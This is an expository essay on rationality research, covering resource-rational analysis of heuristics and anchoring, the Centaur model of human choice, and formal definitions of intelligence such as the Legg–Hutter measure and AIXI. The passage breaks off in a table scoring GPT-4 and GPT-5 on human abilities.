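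Elqayam and Evans wanted psychologists to describe reasoning without evaluating it. That would avoid the mistake of deriving norms from data, but teachers, doctors and designers still need to know which methods are better. Tomat, in *Linking the Normative and the Descriptive*, accepts that norms can't be derived from data but thinks data can constrain them by showing what we can realistically expect of people.

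Data can also support an "ought" when combined with a goal. If a doctor wants to identify high-risk patients, and three questions identify them better than any other method she has time for, she has good reason to use them. The experiments establish that the questions work better than those other methods, but the doctor supplies the goal and the assumption that she should take effective means to it.

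This makes it harder to call a heuristic irrational because of a laboratory test. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, points out that every well-known heuristic fails somewhere, so a single failure is weak evidence of irrationality. A critic has to show that the heuristic often fails in the conditions for which its defenders recommend it. Defenders, in turn, have to specify those conditions in advance, or they could excuse any failure by blaming the environment.

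### "Ought" and "can"

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is the most direct way to derive limits on norms from facts about people. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and Thorstad thinks nobody can be required to reason beyond their abilities either. He adds that reasoning within those abilities may still take more time or effort than it is worth, just as someone who can walk from Oxford to London may be irrational not to take the train.

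Richard Feldman and Earl Conee deny that this holds for belief. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of their cases, a mother can't bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime. Many people would say that she ought to believe he is guilty if the evidence supports it, even though she can't. "Ought" may have two meanings here. It can mean that a belief fits the evidence, or it can express a demand on a person, whom others might blame for failing to meet it. Her limits matter to the demand but not to whether the belief fits the evidence.

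Lowering the standard of rationality to what people can do raises the problem of how far to lower it. Christopher Cherniak, who calculated how long it would take to check 140 beliefs for consistency, proposed that a rational person need only remove some inconsistencies some of the time. Kwame Anthony Appiah doubted that this was demanding enough, since a person who fixed a few inconsistencies on Tuesdays and none on other days would satisfy it. But Cherniak also draws on memory research and requires more of people when the relevant information is easy for them to recall, so his standard depends partly on psychological findings.

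The principle excuses people who don't check every combination of their beliefs, and Liu's regulator, who can't work out what her evidence implies. It is a much weaker excuse for errors on the Linda problem, because applying the conjunction rule takes almost no calculation, and 64% of the graduate students with statistics courses avoided the fallacy. A beginner who has never learned to treat the rule as decisive has a better excuse, but that is also a reason to teach her to do so.

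### Choosing a measure of success

Gigerenzer has argued that cognitive strategies must meet more important requirements than internal consistency. Perfectly coherent beliefs can all be badly wrong, and a person with a few inconsistent beliefs may predict very well. Still, the take-the-best heuristic needs a consistent order of cues, and the comparison between it and regression replaced coherence with another formal standard, the share of correct predictions on new cases.

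The share of correct decisions isn't always the right thing to measure. If 30 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent, a program that approves everything is right 97% of the time and catches no fraud. A program that flags 25 of the fraudulent payments and 50 honest ones is right 94.5% of the time and is probably much more useful. Its advantage depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with annoying a customer. A bank can measure some of these harms, but it has to decide which ones matter.

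The choice of standard can create an apparent difference in how well people perform different tasks. Psychologists often describe people as nearly optimal at tasks like pointing at a target but poor at choosing between gambles. In 2013, Andreas Jarvstad and colleagues compared the two, along with a mental arithmetic task, and found that much of the gap came from how researchers had scored the tasks. People did well at both pointing and choosing between gambles when judged by the usual standards for pointing, but badly at both when judged by the usual standards for gambles.

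## Resource-rational analysis of human thought

Research on heuristics has produced a long list of mental shortcuts but no general way to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Resource-rational analysis is an attempt to make such predictions by assuming that the mind makes the best use of limited time, memory and attention, and then working out which shortcut such a mind would take. The assumption of optimality comes from formal theory, and the assumptions about the mind's limits are supposed to come from empirical research.

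In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that psychologists need strong assumptions like these because infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Someone who answers "12" to 7 + 5 may have remembered the sum, counted up from 7, or taken 3 from the 5 to make 10 and then added the remaining 2. Reaction times and mistakes rule out some mechanisms but never leave only one.

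### Marr's levels and Anderson's rational analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents its data, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. For a shop till, the computational problem is addition. The correct total is the same whether the till adds in decimal or binary, and whether it uses gears or silicon.

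The name "computational" is misleading. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) point out in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* that an ideal solution can count at the computational level even if nobody can compute it. Perfect chess, Bayesian updating and maximising expected utility are all ideal solutions in this sense.

In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson proposed using ideal solutions to predict behaviour, assuming that evolution and learning have adapted the mind to its environment. In his method, called rational analysis, the researcher specifies the mind's goals, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about computing limits, derives the best behaviour, and compares it with the evidence. If the predictions are wrong, she starts again with different assumptions.

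Memory was an early success for this approach. A mind that can't search everything it has stored should look first for whatever it is most likely to need. Anderson and Lael Schooler measured this likelihood in sources such as newspaper headlines, where a word is more likely to appear tomorrow if it has appeared often and recently. A model that ranks memories this way, and stops searching when continuing isn't worth the effort, correctly predicted how the frequency, recency and spacing of practice affect recall.

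Rational analysis stays mostly at the computational level. It predicts what people will do but explains little about how they do it, and it cannot easily account for errors caused by limited time or memory.

### The procedure

Resource-rational analysis adds the shortage to the problem. Lieder and Griffiths describe five steps:

1. State the function: what problem does this part of the mind solve, and what is the ideal solution?
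2. Posit an architecture: which basic operations can the mind use, what does each one cost, and how much is a more accurate answer worth?
3. Derive the algorithm that gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the problem or the architecture where the predictions fail, then repeat, or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

Griffiths and colleagues recommend including no limits in the first step. A researcher can then compare people with the unlimited ideal, add limits one at a time, and see which limit accounts for which error.

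The third step applies bounded optimality, with the brain as the machine and heuristics as its programs. If *H* is the set of heuristics that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h] \Big)$$

where *u* is the utility of the judgment or decision that results. Like Icard's formula for programs, this is utility minus cost.

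This problem looks harder than the original one, but Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of it, so that a person facing a decision usually has a simple rule ready and doesn't have to work one out. The method is therefore least reliable where there has been little chance to adapt, as with new environments, rare situations, or beliefs about astronomy that have no practical effect.

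### How many samples to take

The simplest architecture in this literature has one basic operation, imagining a possible outcome. Each imagined outcome is a mental sample, drawn with the probability that the person's beliefs assign to it. Suppose a person is choosing between two options and picks the one that most of her samples favour. Each sample favours the better option with probability 0.7. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0.

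| Samples | Chance of being right | Value at 0.05 per sample | Value at 0.02 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.650 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.524 | 0.734 |

The second and third samples together add 8.4 percentage points of accuracy. If each sample carries a penalty of 0.05, the two carry a total penalty of 0.10, which exceeds the gain of 0.084, so she should decide after one. If the penalty is 0.02 per sample, five samples are best.

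Deciding from a single mental sample may explain probability matching. If one button pays off 70% of the time and another 30%, people tend to press the first about 70% of the time. They win on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, but would win on 70% if they always pressed the first button. Someone who takes one mental sample before each press would behave this way. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues calculated how many samples earn the most reward per unit of time over many decisions. As Lieder and Griffiths report, one sample is best if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining the action. Higher stakes justify more samples, and in experiments people do move from matching towards always choosing the better option as the money increases.

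The explanation is less convincing for someone who has pressed the buttons hundreds of times, since she could remember which one is better and stop sampling.

### Anchoring and adjustment

The method's best-known application is to anchoring, a bias that Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, called the anchor, and adjust too little.

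Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, asked how much adjustment would be enough. In their analysis, the goal is to report the number with the lowest expected error, given what the person knows, and the basic operation is a small adjustment. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest might start from 100°C and consider 96°C. If 96 seems more plausible, she moves there. If a later proposal seems half as plausible as her current value, she accepts it half the time. *Pause before action*, a later study that reuses the model, identifies this procedure as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to sample from distributions they can't calculate directly.

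After enough adjustments, the starting point no longer matters. But each adjustment takes time, so the best number of adjustments minimises the total expected loss from time and error. Suppose a person's first guess is 20 units too low and each adjustment removes, on average, a fifth of the remaining error. The first four adjustments remove 4, 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05 units, and a fifth would remove 1.64. If the time an adjustment takes is worth 2 units of error, they should stop after four, still 8.2 units too low on average. If the time is worth only 1 unit, they should make seven and end up 4.2 units too low. Some bias remains in both cases because the time needed to remove it is worth more than the gain in accuracy.

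Lieder and colleagues report that the model accounts for ten known features of anchoring. They review findings that people adjust less under time pressure, when distracted and after drinking alcohol, which fits a shortage of resources well.

### Predicting when the bus will leave

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) tested the model by varying the penalties for time and error separately. Online participants saw a bus timetable, the times of ten earlier departures and the time a passenger reached the stop. They then clicked on a timeline to predict when he would leave. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both or neither.

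The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions. It gave them no anchor, so the team estimated each participant's starting point from the pattern of answers. The second had 43 participants, who first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. The table shows how far the answers moved from the estimated starting point towards the true departure time.

| Condition | No anchor given | Anchor given |
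|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly, as the model predicts. The result of the second experiment is more surprising, because earlier researchers had often found that financial incentives did not reduce the influence of an anchor supplied by the experimenter.

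The percentages themselves are harder to interpret because departure times were partly random, so even an ideal predictor would have guessed too late for the earliest buses and too early for the latest. Part of the shortfall from 100% is therefore not due to anchoring. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the buses were about equally unpredictable in each.

The low anchor was three minutes after the first bus was due and the high anchor three minutes after the second, so they were 20 minutes apart on one route. Yet the starting points estimated from people's answers were only about three minutes apart, at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes. Participants seem to have taken some account of the number in the question without starting from it. They may have treated it as a hint, as people reasonably do in conversation, or it may have brought certain departure times to mind. *Falsifying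 the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor. This counts mainly against older theories in which people know which way to adjust, because the resource-rational model allows steps in either direction.

Nor did people maximise their points. When they lost points for time but not for errors, the best policy was to click anywhere immediately, which would have made their answers unrelated to the true times. Instead, they moved about a fifth of the way in the first experiment and a quarter in the second. Possible explanations are that people like to be right or that they bring habits from outside the laboratory. The first experiment also paid only one cent per 100 points, which gave people little reason to change a habit. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, because they tested only two levels of each penalty, they can't tell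 whether people adjust their effort gradually or just switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

### Costs that fit any data

Critics of rational models object to changes made after seeing the results, such as adding a preference for accuracy. In the sampling example, taking three samples is optimal if each costs between about 0.026 and 0.042, and taking five is optimal if each costs between about 0.019 and 0.026. Every odd number of samples is optimal at some cost, so a psychologist who chooses the cost after seeing the results can explain any odd number as rational.

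Critics made this complaint about Bayesian models of the mind before resource-rational analysis had a name. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that many such models had too little contact with measured environments or psychological mechanisms. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared the models to just-so stories, because researchers could adjust the assumptions until a model matched the data and seldom checked whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model did as well. Griffiths and colleagues grant that Anderson's procedure has no rule for when to stop revising. Including the time and effort of thinking in the analysis makes the problem worse, since it gives the modeller more to adjust.

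Defenders of Bayesian modelling replied that one result cannot refute a general framework, although each specific model built with it can be wrong. This is fair, but a specific model can be shown to be wrong only if researchers stop adjusting it at some point. One way to do this is to estimate the cost of a sample in one task and use that estimate to predict behaviour in another. If someone takes three samples because each costs 0.03 of the reward, doubling the reward halves the relative cost to 0.015. She should then take seven samples, and the model is wrong if she takes five.

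Lieder and Griffiths accept most of the objection. They want researchers to measure limits independently, for example with tests of memory capacity or processing speed, and to judge a model with fitted costs by whether it predicts findings it wasn't designed to explain. They concede that researchers often have to estimate the costs by fitting them, which makes the models hard to falsify in practice. They are less consistent about whether resource rationality is a standard for judging people. In one passage they describe it as a tool for building models and not a new standard, but in another they propose redefining "cognitive bias" as a violation of it. By their own account, a derived heuristic can serve as a standard only when someone has established the limits it was derived from.

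Some of the evidence comes from tests that the method could have failed. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that automatically searches for the best strategy, and applied it to a game in which players choose between bets with hidden payoffs. The players know how likely each colour of ball is, and can click to reveal what a bet pays for a given colour. When the stakes were low and one colour was very likely, the program found a strategy that psychologists had not described before. A player using it checks only the payoffs for that colour and takes the first bet that pays enough, which combines take-the-best with Simon's satisficing. In a later experiment, people used this strategy in the kind of problem for which it was optimal, although nobody had chosen the costs to produce that result.

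Other findings fit resource-rational analysis less well. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most dots are moving, people collect more evidence than would maximise their reward. In belief polarisation, contrary evidence makes someone hold a belief more strongly, as when a prophecy fails and its followers become more devoted. A shortage of time or memory does not obviously explain why evidence against a belief would strengthen it. A modeller could say that the belief has social value, but that changes the assumed goal of the believer rather than the limits on their thinking.

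Even a model that fits behaviour well may not identify the mechanism behind it. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time taken, but chose the same planning step as the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Different strategies can perform almost equally well. For example, after subtracting 0.02 per sample, taking five samples has a net value of 0.737 and taking seven has a net value of 0.734, a difference too small for evolution or learning to strongly favour one over the other.

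### One limit or many

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make the related complaint that models of decision-making limit time, models of memory limit storage and models of language limit the effort of speaking, so the explanations have little in common. They propose a single limit instead, the amount of information that can pass through a system. For visual memory, this amount measures how well someone could reconstruct the original image from what she retrieves. She remembers fine details if her capacity is high, but only that a boy was eating an apple if it is low. Rate-distortion theory, which comes from engineering, describes how to lose as little as possible at a given capacity.

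A single limit would be much easier to test, because a capacity estimated in one task should hold in others that use the same system. But it explains less about thinking that takes many steps, where time can run out even if every fact fits in memory. Bates and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious how to apply their theory to other parts of cognition.

Their complaint matters more as the method spreads. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) applies it to reading, *A Resource-Rational Principle for Modeling Visual Attention Control* (2026) to where people look, and *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) to bottlenecks in solving mathematical problems. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that people build their mental model of a situation as they need it. All four concern tasks that draw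 on attention and memory, so researchers could use them to check whether the same person has the same limits in each. If every task needs its own set of limits, the models do not form a single theory of the mind, even though they share a method.

Artificial systems avoid part of this difficulty. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) treats the extra text that language models generate before answering as a possible case of resource rationality. An experimenter can count the tokens (words or pieces of words) and knows how much computation each one takes, but has to infer how much effort a mental sample takes a person.

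### Intractable problems

Exact Bayesian inference is generally too slow for any realistic machine, so no brain does it in full. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that the usual reply, that brains approximate it, does not solve the problem. For many common kinds of inference, no fast method can guarantee an answer within any fixed degree of accuracy, unless some standard conjectures in computer science are false.

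Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, adds that a limited mind may do better not to approximate the ideal at all. Heuristics with no Bayesian basis sometimes beat approximate Bayesian inference that uses the same resources. Researchers who apply the method often start from the ideal solution and consider only ways to approximate it, usually by sampling. Davis's objection applies to this practice but not to the formula, which allows any heuristic the brain can carry out.

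Another reply is that the proofs concern the worst case and people face easier problems. For example, exact inference is fast if each of 40 variables depends only on the one before it. Van Rooij and her colleagues want theorists to state such restrictions and check that they hold in real life. This turns a vague appeal to approximation into a testable claim, though the variables in tasks outside the laboratory are rarely specified.

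Finding the best heuristic may be intractable too, even if the heuristic is easy to use. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution and learning are also limited, so we should expect people's heuristics to be good but not perfect. This is plausible, but the claim that people are roughly optimal is harder to refute than the claim that they are optimal, especially if nobody can calculate the optimum to check how close people come to it.

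Davis would widen the search to include how the mind represents a problem. Long multiplication is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, and the best way to reason about uncertainty may likewise depend on how the brain represents it. A person watching a shopper in a mall might keep a probability for every shop the shopper could be heading for, or keep track of only the most likely one. Including representations makes the models more realistic but gives the modeller another choice to fit to the data.

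Harald Atmanspacher, Jerome Busemeyer and others go further and question whether probability theory is the right ideal. With ten players who each have three possible moves, a full probability model needs 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 joint probabilities. They suggest using the mathematics of quantum theory instead, in which one three-dimensional space can represent all the players, but then nobody can be certain of every player's move at once. They also doubt that exact probabilities are a sensible starting point for choices such as whom to marry, where people have useful information but no numbers they would trust.

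### Centaur

Researchers can also start from the data without assuming optimality. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this on a large scale with Centaur, a model published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and rewrote them as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, to predict each participant's next choice.

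Centaur's average error was 0.44 for participants whose data were not used in its training, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for these tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Error here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. An error of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%. Centaur also did well when the team changed an experiment's story or structure, and on some tasks of a kind that was not in its training data.

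The main criticism of Centaur is that it predicts choices without explaining them. Someone can likewise predict the next tide from a table of past tides without knowing that the Moon affects them. Centaur has 70 billion adjustable numbers, and we can't tell from its success which mental steps lead a person to a choice. It also lacks some human limits. Bowers, the critic of Bayesian models, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". On some of these tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, although anyone who had read the new instructions would have answered "J". It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that it could use without understanding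 the task.

Binz and colleagues partly answer this by using Centaur to improve theories that people can understand. For an experiment in which participants compared two products using experts' ratings, they had another language model propose a strategy in words. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the proposed strategy did not. Because Centaur could predict these choices, the strategy had to be missing something. Revising it to account for them gave a simple model that predicted about as well as Centaur. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) belongs to the same line of work, since researchers can read symbolic models.

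This procedure would also help with resource-rational models. A poor fit may mean that the theory is wrong or that people are inconsistent, and Centaur gives a rough estimate of how much of the error is avoidable. It can't determine whether the strategy it helps to find is a good use of people's time, because that requires a goal and a way to weigh the time spent against it.

### Measured and fitted limits

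Resource-rational analysis comes closest to uniting the formal and empirical routes when the limits it assumes can be measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, Andrew Howes and colleagues used people's memory capacity, the penalty for a mistake and the time it takes to look up a forgotten item to predict how many items people would choose to memorise. The prediction required both the mathematics and the measurements.

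When researchers choose costs to make a model fit, the resulting formal theory can still summarise many findings, but it assumes that people are rational rather than showing it. The anchoring studies only partly avoid this problem. The experimenters set the penalties for time and error, and people responded in the predicted directions, but nobody has observed or timed the small mental adjustments that the model proposes. Lieder and Griffiths say that at worst their approach could be "a convenient template for slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations", which is still possible for many of its applications.

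Mistakes about people's cognitive limits also matter in practice. Lieder and Griffiths hope to teach people heuristics suited to their abilities instead of drilling them in probability theory, but they warn that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions another use, in AI safety, where it is difficult to align a system with people whose thinking is limited. If a system watches a chess beginner lose her queen and assumes that she plays perfectly, it will conclude that she wanted to lose it. If it assumes that she looks one move ahead, it can infer that she was trying to win. But that inference would be wrong if she saw the loss coming and gave up the queen to let a child win.

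## Defining intelligence by formula or by human abilities

Resource-rational models take human abilities as given and evaluate how well people use them. To compare a person with a machine, or two machines with each other, researchers need a definition of intelligence that applies to both. Some define it by a formula for how well an agent performs across all the tasks a computer could set. Others score machines on each item in a list of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results.

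Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the best-known formula. It condenses informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into the single idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To express this mathematically, Legg and Hutter needed a measure of how simple an environment is.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

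Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think people answer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

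Kolmogorov complexity gives "simplest" an exact meaning. The complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *p* is a program, *l*(*p*) is its length, and *U* is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For nearly all random strings of a trillion bits, no program much shorter than the string can print it.

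No program can calculate *K* for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no short program can print a string that complex.

Solomonoff induction uses the same idea for prediction. It gives a prior weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup> to every hypothesis that a computer could express about how the data arise, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour, and loses that advantage only if the rival predicts the data much better. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets out a limit on the number of mistakes the method makes when some program generates the sequence, which is a multiple of the sequence's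 complexity.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the agent should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. The agent's universal intelligence is

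$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) after any history. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and *μ* is one of them. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, so 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. The sum, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's score.

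The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that only records which actions have earned rewards scores higher than both. Planning ahead raises the score further. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom earns a small reward at once, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down, which earns a reward 16 times as large. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

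Weighting environments by simplicity has a drawback. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score then depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score far above some learning algorithms on this measure, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

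*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter defend the razor with a game. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" For the first twelve rounds, "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. On the thirteenth, unknown to the player, he will shoot anyone who answers "yes". They argue that "yes" is still the intelligent answer, and that a player who survives by missing the pattern is just lucky. Most people would agree, but the example shows only that intelligent agents should bet on what is likely. It doesn't establish that each extra bit in a pattern's description makes it exactly half as likely, which the formula requires.

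### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.9. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze takes 3 bits and the shortest for the card game takes 5, so the weights are ⅛ and <sup>1</sup>⁄<sub>32</sub>. Agent A scores 0.8 × ⅛ + 0.2 × <sup>1</sup>⁄<sub>32</sub>, or about 0.106. On another machine, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3.

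| Reference machine | Maze | Card game | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.106 | 0.066 |
| Second | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.050 | 0.122 |

Agent A is the more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither has changed.

Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. They had some reason to expect this, since any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. Changing machines therefore alters every complexity by at most the length of that program. For Solomonoff induction, this means at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, which hardly matters in a long enough sequence.

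An agent that acts has less protection, because an early mistake can cut it off from everything it might have learned later. Leike and Hutter showed how severe this problem can be for AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives each computable environment its Solomonoff weight, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Υ is expected reward under those weights, so AIXI has the highest possible Υ by construction, but only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

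Leike and Hutter designed a machine on which a very short program produces the following environment. It behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Because the program is short, AIXI gives this environment a high prior probability. If that probability is 99%, departing from the policy can be worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It also never corrects its belief, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out whether the penalty is real. In a prediction task, it might keep getting only one bit in three right, when random guessing would get one in two.

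The same construction shows that scores on the measure depend on the choice of reference machine. A suitable choice can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Nobody has found a working criterion for which machines are natural, which weakens the reply that such machines are contrived and that a natural one would avoid the problem. One could require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one be able to imitate each other using short translation programs. But by Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that makes AIXI 99% sure of the trap needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translation in the other direction is longer, but it mainly has to describe the ordinary machine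 and the favoured policy, and doing nothing is easy to describe. The requirement also can't be applied until someone has picked the ordinary machine.

Making the agent explore more would reduce its dependence on the reference machine. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores enough to approach the best possible average reward in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. To do so, it has to try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward.

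### An agent outside its own hypotheses

AIXI is not computable, partly because *K* is not, but this alone need not disqualify it as a definition. Legg and Hutter compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets that definition, but statisticians can test for one regularity at a time. Similarly, one could estimate Υ by running an agent in many randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) took this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

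A more serious problem is that AIXI's hypotheses cannot include a world that contains AIXI. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a program could predict every computable sequence well. Another program could run it, check which next bit it gave the higher probability, and always print the other. The output would be a computable sequence that the first program predicted badly, so no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that stronger computers don't help. Even if both the hypotheses and the predictor can use a device that answers otherwise uncomputable questions, the best predictor is still harder to compute than its hypotheses.

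AIXI therefore treats itself as outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her brain. A real machine is part of the world it acts in, and events there can alter its program.

The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter showed mathematically that this can fail even in a trivial world, where the reward at each step equals the bit the agent has just chosen. After some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule. Adjusting the probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic environments. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and nobody knows whether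 the agent would choose such a sequence itself.

A more successful repair uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. For example, a program might ask whether it will print 1 with probability above ½ and then do the opposite of the answer, so any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability, so the program prints 1 with probability exactly ½. A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can be part of one of them.

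Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used this to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They present it as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem, which Kosoy and Pathak still describe as open. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can never compute how close those approximations are.

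*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even a simple partial rule, such as that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, when the other bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle learns such rules, and also rules that only place bounds on the probability of the next bit. For rules of the second kind, its predictions almost surely approach the permitted range. A credal set expresses the same sort of partial knowledge, but this predictor uses a single probability.

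All of these agents still have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the main limitation of the approach. The repairs let an agent reason about a world that contains it, but they don't cover how someone should bet on a digit of π without enough computing power to calculate it.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes an empirical approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To specify these abilities, it adapts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or short-term memory. The adapted version has ten abilities, each weighted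 at 10%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
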